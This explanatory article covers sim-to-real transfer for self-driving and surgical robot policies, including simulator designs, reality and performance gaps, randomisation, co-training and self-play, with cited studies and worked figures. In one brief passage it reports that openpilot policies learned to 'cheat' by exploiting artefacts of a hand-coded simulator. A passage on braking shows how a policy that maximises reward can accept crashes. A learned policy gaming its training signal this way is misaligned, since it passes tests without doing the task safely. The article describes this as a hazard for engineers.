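# Simulation-to-reality transfer in autonomous driving and surgical robots, and what it can support in a safety claim

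## What does it mean for learned behaviour to transfer from simulation to reality?

Simulation-to-reality transfer, or sim-to-real transfer, means training a robot's control software in a computer model of the world and then running it on a physical machine. Developers use it where practice on the real machine is slow, expensive or dangerous, as in driving and surgery. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that learning to drive by trial and error takes far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. In surgery, the people who could repeatedly demonstrate a movement to a robot are already in short supply in the operating room.

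In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and then ran it on a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. The van followed other cars, avoided obstacles and dealt with stop signs. A policy is the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. This one takes in a top-down map of the road and outputs a curvature and a speed. It learned through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward combined a score from a vision-language model, a network that relates pictures to text, with penalties for events such as collisions. The researchers call the van drives a proof of concept.

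In open surgery, the surgeon pulls tissue aside with a retractor, a hand-held hook, which an assistant usually then holds in place. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SimRetract*, trained a robot arm to take over the hold. They used imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. A script with access to the simulated retractor's exact position, rather than a human, generated the demonstrations, which consisted of 500 complete approaches and 1,000 recoveries from a deliberately disturbed position. The real arm then worked on a phantom, an artificial model of anatomy (here a draped abdomen). It grasped the retractor in 90% of 50 positions that two surgeons had chosen, and in 78% of the 50 the tissue stayed where the surgeon had put it.

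Both are cases of zero-shot transfer, meaning that the policy ran on real hardware with no further training on real data. Neither policy had real practice at its own task, but the term does not rule out calibration or the use of existing networks. The van needed about 30 minutes of calibration, and the network that picks out the road in its camera image had already been trained on Cityscapes, a collection of real street scenes. Wang and colleagues started from π0, an existing robot-control network, and used another existing network to find the retractor in the picture.

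Both groups also ran closed-loop tests, in which the policy's actions change what it sees next. The alternative is to play back a recording and compare the policy's outputs with what the human driver did. Playback is easy to run, but it can't test what happens when a small steering error carries the car somewhere the next picture looks unfamiliar. Policies that learn by imitation are prone to fail this way, and the 1,000 recoveries in the retractor study were meant to prepare the policy for it.

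### Four kinds of simulator

A simulator is a program that computes what a robot would sense and how its surroundings would respond to its actions. The main designs differ in how much of this comes from equations and how much from recorded data.

In a **physics engine**, most of the simulation comes from equations. Programmers write rules for motion and contact, and a renderer computes camera images from 3D models. Isaac Sim, which was used for the retractor policy, recomputed the physics 500 times a second and supplied a new observation 25 times a second. Programmers use data mainly to set constants, such as masses, friction and the optics of the real camera. CARLA also works this way, but its detailed graphics make it slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. Driving researchers therefore also use simpler programs such as Gigaflow, PufferDrive and Waymax, which leave out raw sensor data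 and represent traffic as vehicles and lanes.

**Replay** starts from a recorded drive. When the policy steers a little off the recorded line, the simulator uses 3D geometry to shift the real footage and approximate what the camera would have seen from there. The company comma trained earlier versions of its driver-assistance software this way. According to its release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the simulator could handle only small departures from the recorded speed, which made it hard to show the policy examples of speeding up or slowing down, and the resulting models did not reliably drive at reasonable speeds on the highway.

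A **reconstruction** is a 3D model of a real place, computed from recordings, that a renderer can draw from positions where there was no camera. It too is limited by what was recorded. Waymo (2026) notes that the image breaks down when the simulated route strays too far from the original drive, because the drive didn't record what should fill the view. The same method is beginning to be used for hospitals. Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins described making a 3D counterpart of an operating room and trying variations of a clearing-up task in it before a humanoid robot attempted the task in a physical mock-up (Health Data Management, *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms before moving them*, 2026).

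A **world model** learns nearly everything from data. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict future sensor data from present data and an action, and it serves as a simulator when each prediction is fed back in as the next input. comma's world model learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, and the policy in openpilot 0.11 learned from the videos and driving plans that the world model generated. NVIDIA's OmniDreams can show a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight. Waymo's world model generates lidar (laser ranging) as well as camera images, and can simulate a tornado or an elephant on the road. But if a fleet has never recorded a tornado, there is no recording to check the simulated one against, and no programmed law of motion constrains what the network generates.

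### The reality gap and the performance gap

None of these simulators is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two quantities that are easy to confuse.

The reality gap is a difference between two environments, whatever policy is running in them. Take a state $s$ (where everything is and how it is moving) and an action $a$. The simulator gives one probability distribution over what happens next, $T_{\text{sim}}$, and the real world has another, $T_{\text{real}}$. If $D$ measures how far two distributions diverge, the part of the gap due to dynamics is

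$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

The perception part has the same form, with sensor readings in place of next states. Both parts are averages over situations that come up in reality, so a simulator can have a small average gap and still be badly wrong about rare events, which are much of what a safety engineer wants to know about.

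The performance gap belongs to one particular policy $\pi$:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

$J$ is the expected return, which is the total reward the policy earns in a run, with later rewards counted somewhat less than earlier ones, averaged over all the ways the run could turn out. If the retractor arm earns 1 for a grasp and 0 for a miss, and we ignore the discount for lateness, $J$ is the grasp rate. Wang and colleagues measured 94% in simulation and 90% on the phantom, so the performance gap is about 0.04. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 50 runs in each setting, with 47 grasps in simulation and 45 on the phantom.

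A policy can have a small performance gap and still perform poorly. The same group trained a version without the recovery demonstrations, and it grasped the retractor in 80% of simulated runs and 78% of real ones. Its gap was smaller than the full policy's, but it performed worse in both settings and preserved the surgeon's retraction in only 34% of real trials. Aljalbout and colleagues state the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimising the performance gap. Taken literally, that would favour a policy that fails equally in simulation and reality, so the objective also has to include the return in reality.

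A large reality gap does not have to produce a large performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot replicate the real world exactly and does not need to, as long as the policy is robust to the differences. In the retractor study, for example, the simulator does not faithfully copy any operating room. The researchers blacked out everything in the camera image except the retractor, both in simulation and on the real arm, so the look of the room could not influence the policy. They also ended each demonstrated approach with a straight 3 cm entry, which leaves room to correct the arm's drift before the gripper closes.

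A simulator that is accurate in most respects may still have one flaw that earns reward, and training tends to produce policies that exploit it. The openpilot notes describe policies that learned to "cheat" by using artefacts of the company's hand-coded simulator.

### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: dynamics (how things move), perception (what the sensors output), actuation (how commands become motion) and system design (everything from communication delays to how a run is scored). The van and the retractor arm provide an example of each.

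| Source of the gap | The van | The retractor arm |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Wheelbase and the grip between tyre and road differ from those of the simulated car | The simulator has no deformable tissue; it represents retraction only by the position of the instrument |
| Perception | CARLA supplies a clean map of the surroundings on every side; the van has to build one from a single forward camera | The renderer supplies an exact outline of the retractor; on the real arm a network has to find it, with errors |
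| Actuation | Steering ratio and actuator lag mean that the same command produces a different turn | The real controller responds differently, so the arm drifts off the path the policy learned |
| System design | The reward exists only during training, so researchers need another yardstick on the road | A simulated grasp counts if the retractor drops by less than 20 mm; on the phantom, full success also requires that the tissue stay put |

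These causes compound. Huang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar observations lead a car's policy to issue unreliable commands, which the vehicle's unfamiliar dynamics then distort further. They estimated part of the resulting loss in performance within the CARLA simulator. With a perfect map and direct control of the simulated car, their best policy completed 57% of test runs. Switching to commands that a real vehicle can follow brought this down to 37%, and replacing the perfect map with one built from a single camera brought it to 27%. The tests used only ten routes, so the order of the losses is more informative than their exact size.

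System design is the easiest of the four to overlook, because some of it consists of precautions, such as virtual walls or slowing the robot to a safe stop when messages go missing. Simulators almost never include such mechanisms, so a policy may first operate under them on the real machine. If success is scored differently in the simulator and the laboratory, $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are not quite the same quantity, and subtracting them is only approximately meaningful. The 78% in the retractor study has no simulated counterpart.

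### An older problem

The term "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers develop robot controllers by repeatedly testing many candidates and varying the best. This method needs so many trials that researchers mostly ran them in simulation, and the best controllers then did worse on real robots. They called this drop in performance the reality gap, as *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) recounts. Aljalbout and colleagues would call it the performance gap, so "reality gap" in older papers may not mean what it means in theirs.

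One early remedy was to add noise to the simulated sensors. The first experiments suggested that too much noise was better than too little, because it encouraged more general solutions. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) reports that Jakobi and colleagues then found that controllers could evolve to depend on the noise if it was unreasonably high. In 1997 Jakobi proposed wrapping the badly modelled parts of a simulation in an "envelope of noise", so that evolved controllers could not rely on them. He had some success with a six-legged robot, but he gave no general method for choosing where to add noise or how much, and each application took a good deal of experimentation. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, works on much the same principle.

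### Training a policy and supplying evidence about it

Simulation is used in this field to train systems and to test their safety. Waymo says its world model does both, preparing its driving software for rare situations and providing a more rigorous safety benchmark. An error in the simulator has different consequences in training than in testing.

Errors in a simulator used for training, such as missing tissue or the wrong friction, do no harm if the policy then works on a real machine. When a developer offers simulated results as evidence of safety, those results replace real tests, so the simulator's errors become errors in the safety claim. A simulator can be good enough for the first use and still mislead in the second. The one in the retractor study produced a policy that worked, but its results put two other versions of the policy in the wrong order. The version without the blacked-out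 background scored 88% in simulation and 22% on the phantom, while the version without recovery demonstrations scored 80% and 78%. Using the same simulator for training and testing adds a further hazard, because a policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator will still benefit from it in the test.

Simulation can also serve only as evidence, by predicting how a trained policy will perform. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a world model of the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. The researchers trained policies on a dVRK dataset for needle handling and knot tying, then ran each policy ten times per task on the real robot and ten times in the world model to see whether the success rates agreed.

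Researchers usually run intermediate tests between the simulator and the intended use. Driving researchers run a policy on recorded data, in "shadow mode" (on board a car but not in control of it), or on a scaled-down vehicle, and Huang and colleagues observe that many studies go no further. Surgical researchers begin with a phantom, which is a stand-in for a body. Success on a phantom leaves open whether the behaviour will transfer to a real body, and Wang and colleagues name biological tissue or animal models as their next step. *Ex vivo* tests use tissue removed from the body, which has real texture and give but no circulation. One group has automated the clipping and cutting stages of gallbladder removal on such tissue. *In vivo* tests take place in a living body. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that a policy trained in its own simulator, SurRoL, has retracted tissue,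 picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal.

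## Which methods help a policy survive the move to the real world?

Developers can make the simulator more like the real machine, or they can train the policy so that the remaining differences matter less. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend doing both. They advise developers to first shrink the gap between simulation and reality as far as they can and choose a training method that copes with what is left. Developers should then test on the real robot, correct the simulator and retrain.

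### System identification and reconstruction

System identification means adjusting a simulator's constants until it reproduces measurements from the real machine. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), a study of a robot arm with a dexterous hand, describes a typical procedure. The researchers commanded each joint to follow a set of sine waves and recorded how it moved. They then replayed the same commands in the simulator and, joint by joint, searched for the stiffness and damping that brought the simulated movement closest to the recorded one. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's settings and $s_t$ for the state at time $t$, a common way to write the fit is

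$$\hat{\xi} = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_t \left\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) - s_t^{\text{real}} \right\|^2 .$$

Developers fit delays and control frequencies in much the same way. For a car, the list would include steering lag and tyre grip.

A close fit does not prove that the constants are right. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table. The resistance may come from a heavier block, higher friction or both, so very different settings can reproduce the same recording. Those settings would give different results if the robot tried to lift the block.

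Tuning a simulator's constants also can't fix equations of the wrong form. If the simulator treats every object as rigid, no choice of constants will make one bend. Researchers sometimes add a residual model, a neural network that learns the difference between simulated and recorded motion and corrects the simulator's output. They have done this for the air forces on fast drones and for a soft pneumatic arm. However, the network learns only from the recorded motions, and the machine keeps changing afterwards as parts wear, motors heat up and batteries drain.

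Real-to-sim reconstruction applies the same idea to places and objects. Software computes the geometry from images, infers which parts can move and how, assigns physical properties such as mass and friction, and renders the result. Geometry and appearance are easier to recover than movement and physical properties. A photograph of a cupboard doesn't show how heavy the door is, and which way the door swings is hard to tell from a recording in which nobody opens it. Aljalbout and colleagues judge that methods for inferring such joints from video still leave a considerable gap.

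### Domain randomisation

Instead of looking for the one correct setting, domain randomisation trains the policy on many. The developer chooses a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ over simulator settings, draws a new setting for each training run, and looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[ J(\pi; M_{\xi}) \right],$$

where $M_{\xi}$ is the simulated world with settings $\xi$. The settings may be visual, such as lighting and textures, or physical, such as mass, friction and delay. The hope is that reality will look to the policy like one more draw from the distribution.

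In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, an influential early demonstration, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using simulated pictures that were not meant to look realistic. Every picture had random colours and patterns on its surfaces, random lights, up to ten irrelevant objects and a slightly different camera position. On 480 real images the average error was about 1.5 cm, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 textures. With two of the best networks, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. A conventional motion planner produced the movement, so the experiment tested the transfer of perception but not of learned movement.

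OpenAI extended the approach to the simulator's physical settings with a robot hand that learned to manipulate objects in its fingers (2018) and then to solve a Rubik's cube (2019). *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that such work usually begins with calibration, so that the randomised simulators are close enough to the real system to cover it. For the cube, OpenAI also automated the choice of ranges, using software that widened each setting's range as the policy became good at the current one, so that training gradually became harder.

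#### A worked example of coverage

A car braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), that is about 16 m when $\mu = 0.7$ and about 38 m on a slippery road with $\mu = 0.3$.

Suppose a developer trains a policy on values of $\mu$ from 0.6 to 0.9. Stopping distances in training then range from about 13 m to 19 m, so a policy that always brakes 20 m before an obstacle never hits one. On the slippery road, a car using the same policy hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The developer could not have seen this failure in the training results, because training included no road that slippery.

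Widening the range to include 0.3 puts the slippery road into training. But if the policy can't detect how slippery the road is, it has to brake 38 m ahead everywhere, including on dry roads, or have some collisions. Training maximises the average reward, which doesn't necessarily produce a cautious policy. Suppose one run in a hundred is slippery, a collision loses 50 points, and braking early loses 1 point in every run. Late braking then loses half a point per run on average and early braking loses a whole point, so the policy with the highest average reward brakes late and crashes on slippery roads. To avoid this, the developer has to change the reward or the distribution, or optimise for bad cases directly. One such method trains an adversary alongside the policy to apply the disturbances that reduce its performance most.

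Training across a wide range of simulated conditions reduces performance less when the policy has a memory. Such a policy can use the car's response to the last braking to estimate the friction and adjust. Many policies trained with randomisation, including the one for OpenAI's robot hand, use recurrent networks for this reason.

Real data can also help to choose the distribution. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) contrasts static randomisation, which samples from fixed ranges, with adaptive versions that refine the ranges during training. The most advanced of these use real-world data. A statistical version computes how probable each setting is, given the recordings, and samples the more probable settings more often. For the block on the table, the samples would include both a heavy block with low friction and a light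 one with high friction. But a distribution fitted to data from summer driving may leave out ice.

### Domain adaptation by image translation

Domain adaptation works on the sensor data. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes a version in which developers collect simulated and real images and train a network to make the simulated ones look real while keeping the content that the task depends on. The policy then trains on the translated images. Surgical researchers have used image translation for tissue retraction. A related approach trains a network to compute similar features from simulated and real images, until a second network can no longer distinguish the two from those features.

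The method works only if the translator changes the appearance of a scene and leaves its content alone. If it erases a distant cyclist or shifts a lane marking, the simulator's record of the scene no longer matches the picture, and the policy learns from mismatched data. Huang and colleagues also object that the method needs a lot of real data and that developers have to retrain when they change the vehicle. It also addresses only perception, so making a simulated road look wet does not make the simulated car take longer to stop.

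### Simplifying inputs and actions

Developers can also avoid giving the policy details that are hard to simulate. Depth images and point clouds usually transfer better than colour images, because colour depends on lighting and texture, which are difficult to render accurately. The retractor study used blacked-out camera images for the same purpose.

Huang and colleagues simplified the input and output of their driving policy. For the input, a segmentation network labels each pixel of the camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. A geometric projection then places the labels on a top-down map 20 m square, using the camera's height and angle and assuming flat ground. For the output, the policy produces a path curvature $\kappa$, which a separate controller converts into a steering angle $\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$, where $L$ is the distance between the axles. For a bend with a radius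 of 10 m, the same policy output becomes a steering angle of about 16° for the simulated car and 20° for the longer van.

The researchers introduced these changes one at a time because making both at once had led to unstable training. The policy first spent a million training steps learning the new commands with a perfect map, then another half million with maps built from simulated camera images.

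On the road, at no more than 15 km/h, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 car-following trials, 16 of 20 obstacle-avoidance trials and 15 of 20 stop-sign trials. Another policy, trained with a simpler reward and run through the same pipeline, succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials respectively. So the abstraction could transfer good behaviour, but it could not make up for what a policy had failed to learn. All the trials took place on one day with one van.

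Abstraction moves much of the difficulty into the software that builds the simplified map. When Huang and colleagues checked 200 simulated frames, only 42% of the area that the software marked as road within the camera's view was really road. Its marks for vehicles and pedestrians hardly overlapped with their true positions. They attribute the policy's tolerance of such maps to the second training stage, when it trained on them. Had it trained only on perfect maps, it would have been used to the format but not to the errors.

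### Teacher-student training

A simulator has exact information that no real sensor supplies, such as the friction of the road or the position of a hidden object. Teacher-student training makes use of this privileged information without needing it later:

1. Train a teacher policy in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning, with access to the exact state.
2. Run a student policy in the same simulator with only the sensor readings that the real robot will have.
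3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's actions, then put the student on the robot.

The teacher learns quickly because it doesn't have to work out where things are. The script that demonstrated the retractor grasps had the same advantage, though it needed no training. A related method, rapid motor adaptation, trains part of the network to infer hidden properties of the surroundings so that the policy can adjust to them as it runs.

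The student can copy a decision only if its own sensors give some grounds for it. A teacher might slow down because it knows a child is standing behind a parked lorry. The student sees only the lorry, and most parked lorries have no child behind them. Imitation alone teaches it roughly the average of the teacher's responses, but it may be more sensible to edge forward until it can see. Some researchers therefore combine imitation with reinforcement learning, as Radosavovic and colleagues did for a walking humanoid, so that the student also learns from the results of its own actions. The student still learns from simulated physics and sensors, so developers usually add randomisation or abstraction.

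*Best of Sim and Real* (2025) trains a policy to control the robot in simulation from the exact state, then adapts only the perception on the real robot, using a few demonstrations.

### Training on simulated and real data together

Co-training mixes demonstrations from both worlds in one training run. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}},$$

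where each $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions. In practice, $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from the simulator. As *HyperSim* (2026) points out, $\alpha = 1$ is the zero-shot case.

The researchers tested six tasks on a kitchen arm and a humanoid, with 50 or 20 real demonstrations per task. Software generated thousands of simulated demonstrations from small sets that humans had performed in simulation. Policies trained on real data alone succeeded in 45.3% of trials on average, and adding simulated data raised this to 83.2%. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cupboard door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the averages are about 52% and 80%.

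Some of the gain came from simulated data covering situations that the real demonstrations lacked. In one experiment, the researchers removed every real demonstration with the object in the middle of the workspace, kept such cases in the simulated data, and tested the robots with the object there. Adding the simulated data raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100%, but the arm's only from 11% to 28%.

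The method is sensitive to the mix of real and simulated data. On a cup-moving task with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best value of $\alpha$ was 99%, close to the simulated share of the pooled demonstrations. An even split did worse, and raising the simulated share to 99.5% or more cut success from 95% to as low as 60%. Leaving the simulated camera in its default position instead of roughly matching the real one reduced success on the same task to 70%.

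*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) examined a single task, pushing an object across a surface, in more than 800 real trials. Adding simulated data improved performance up to a plateau, and adding real data raised that plateau. The best policies learned to distinguish simulated images from real ones, and some visual difference between the two helped. This raises doubts about methods that try to make simulation and reality indistinguishable, and about the view in HyperSim that co-training works by encouraging features common to both. A plausible explanation is that the right push differs between simulation and reality because the physics differs, so a policy that can distinguish them can learn from the simulator without copying its errors.

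*Physical AI* (2026) also reports, from the same experiments, that mixing simulated and real data throughout training worked better than training in simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that most co-training still uses simulation only as a source of demonstrations. Its method adds reinforcement learning in the simulator, so the policy also learns by trial and error, while the real data keep it anchored to the actual robot.

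### Which method suits which gap

The table follows the classification by Aljalbout and colleagues of the gaps that each method can reduce or overcome.

| Method | Part of the gap | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|
| System identification | Dynamics | Recordings of the machine's movements |
| Domain randomisation | Potentially all parts | None, though recordings help to set the ranges |
| Image translation | Perception | A collection of real images |
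| Input abstraction | Perception | Camera calibration, and often a network trained on real images |
| Action abstraction | Actuation | Measurements of the vehicle or arm |
| Teacher-student training | Perception, dynamics and actuation | None |
| Co-training | Potentially all parts | Demonstrations of the task |

No single method performs best overall in recent work, and most successful systems combine several. AdaDexTrack first identified the joint constants, then randomised the values it could not determine precisely, with the widest ranges for the mass and friction of the objects. When a robot can safely collect a few dozen real demonstrations, co-training has the strongest measured results, though mostly on picking things up and putting them down. The planar-pushing experiments suggest that better physics may help more than better graphics in pushing tasks. When the main obstacle is a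 camera image or a vehicle-specific command, abstraction can work without any real-world practice, as it did for the van at low speed.

Co-training is hardest to use for the dangerous events that safety engineers most want it to cover, because nobody can collect fifty real demonstrations of a child running in front of a speeding car or of a torn artery in a patient. Surgical robots also work almost entirely on liquids and deformable objects, which Maddukuri and colleagues warn are still difficult to simulate accurately.

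### What the methods leave uncovered

Tobin and colleagues measured the effect of leaving something out of the randomisation. They trained one version of their network on pictures without irrelevant objects. With nothing else on the real table, its error was 1.5 cm, almost as good as the full version's 1.3 cm. With other objects present, its error was 7.2 cm, against 1.8 cm for the full version. Training did sometimes carry over to things the network had never seen, but the researchers could only find that out by testing it. With a network trained on scenes containing geometric shapes, 9 of 10 grasps succeeded when unfamiliar food packages were on the table.

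The driving policy generalised less well. Huang and colleagues trained it in one simulated town and tested it in four others, where its success rate fell to between 0 and 10%. The original version, with its perfect map and direct control, did just as badly. Both versions failed on new roads and traffic within the simulator, so the bridges between simulator and van did not cause the failure.

Huang and colleagues also prove what they call a transfer guarantee, which bounds how much return the policy can lose on the road. One term in the bound depends on $\delta$, the distance between the observations in the last stage of training and those on the road. It is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size and later rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ at each step, the term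 is

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The researchers used $\gamma = 0.98$, which makes the theorem's bound on the loss $5{,}000\,R_{\max}\,\delta$. The return can only lie between $-50\,R_{\max}$ and $50\,R_{\max}$, so the loss can never exceed $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound reaches that maximum at $\delta = 0.02$. The theorem is therefore informative only when the road is almost indistinguishable from the training data.

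All these methods protect a policy against differences between simulation and reality that someone has either varied in the simulator or recorded in the real world. The policy may also cope with other differences, but the methods don't guarantee that it will.

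## How are driving systems trained on simulated miles?

A simulated mile is a mile that driving software covers in a simulator. To produce one, a developer needs a road layout, a starting point, a destination, other road users, and a way to tell the software what is around the car, which can be full sensor data or just a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The other road users are especially difficult to simulate because they should respond to what the car does. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes making these road users realistic as a fundamental challenge for current traffic simulation.

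### Where the traffic comes from

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay the log of a real drive. The developer puts the new software in control of the car and makes all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This works only while the software drives much as the original driver did, because the other road users can't respond to anything it does differently.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 m/s with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. The new driving policy detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes at 3 m/s², which the original driver did not do. The replayed car behind keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap in about 3.7 seconds and hits the test car at a relative speed of 11 m/s. A real driver would probably have braked. If training penalises the policy for this crash, the policy learns not to brake for pedestrians when a car is behind it.

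Replay can also make bad driving look safe. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed driver slows at the same moment, however aggressively the new software merges.

Waymo calls replay "open-loop simulation" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and considers it insufficient because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Replay can be partly closed-loop, in that the software's actions change where the car is and what it sees, but not what anyone else does. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts at-fault collisions separately from all collisions. One of the policies it tested collided in 2.0% of replayed scenes but was at fault in only 0.7%.

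Developers can instead program the other drivers with rules. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common choice, adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. A rule-based driver does react, but only as its rules specify, so it won't hesitate at a junction or wave someone through unless a programmer has written that in. Rahmani and colleagues explain that these models reproduce important overall traffic patterns but struggle with the variety of individual drivers.

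Learned road users are neural networks trained on recorded human driving. The basic method is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. Some simulators use one network to control all road users at once. Others give each road user its own policy, which is closer to real traffic, where no driver knows what the others intend. Both kinds can react to the test car, but cloned drivers, like other imitation policies, tend to drift into situations that the recordings don't cover.

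A developer can also alter the recorded scene, for example by adding a cyclist to a logged junction or changing the weather or the traffic lights. In a wholly generated scene, software chooses the layout, the road users and their starting positions. Altered and generated scenes give the policy practice with events that the fleet has rarely or never met. However, the crash rate across a mix of scenes chosen by the developer is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads, unless the developer also knows how often each kind of scene occurs there.

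### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy being trained control the simulated traffic. The developer doesn't need a separate model of human drivers, and the traffic improves along with the policy. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, without showing it any human driving (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025).

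The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. One network controls all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, and points marking the lanes and road edges, with some noise. It receives no camera images. The road users start at random places on one of eight maps and drive to random destinations. The maps contain 136 km of drivable lanes in total, and the software stretches, skews and flips the maps to create variety.

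The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, r_t^{(i)},$$

where the terms $r_t^{(i)}$ reward reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalise running red lights or stop signs and accelerating harshly. The simulator draws the weights $w_i$ at random for each road user and gives them to the network as an input. Some road users therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user sees anyone else's weights, so the policy has to learn to cope with drivers whose priorities it doesn't know. After training, the developer can choose the weights of a careful driver.

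Difficult skills appeared late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion they had begun to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion every car got through reliably.

The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The researchers attributed nine to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they judged only five to be avoidable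 and the policy's fault. The simulation's rule-based drivers caused more than half of the 187, for example by swerving into the car. These are the researchers' own judgements, but they suggest that such benchmarks partly measure the quality of the simulated traffic.

The researchers also report an average of 17.5 years of simulated driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For reference, they note that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The two figures are not comparable as measures of safety. For the simulated figure, the researchers reduced the noise in the vehicles' movements, let the policy act more often, and set every road user's weights to favour safety, so the policy was driving among careful copies of itself.

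None of these tests used a real car, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that developers will need transfer methods before anyone can make claims about self-play policies in the physical world. The tests also left out most of the perception problem, since the policy didn't have to find other road users in an image.

#### Adding a little human driving

When copies of a driving policy train together, they can settle on habits that suit each other but work badly with people. If training rewards only reaching a destination safely, the policy may drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges in putting self-play policies on real roads.

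Gigaflow's reward terms discourage the worst of these habits. Its creators call the reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and object that tuning them takes a lot of work. Their own reward is simply +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. To make the driving more human, they first trained an imitation policy $\tau$ on a small amount of recorded driving. They then froze it and trained the self-play policy $\pi$ to minimise

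$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the two policies' action probabilities for each observation $o$ that the self-play policy receives. This penalty is large when an action is likely under $\tau$, which imitates a human, but very unlikely under $\pi$.

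The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes, each nine seconds long, in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements. SMART, the comparison system, learns mainly by imitation.

| Training method | Human driving used | Reached destination safely | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
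| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 65.4% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

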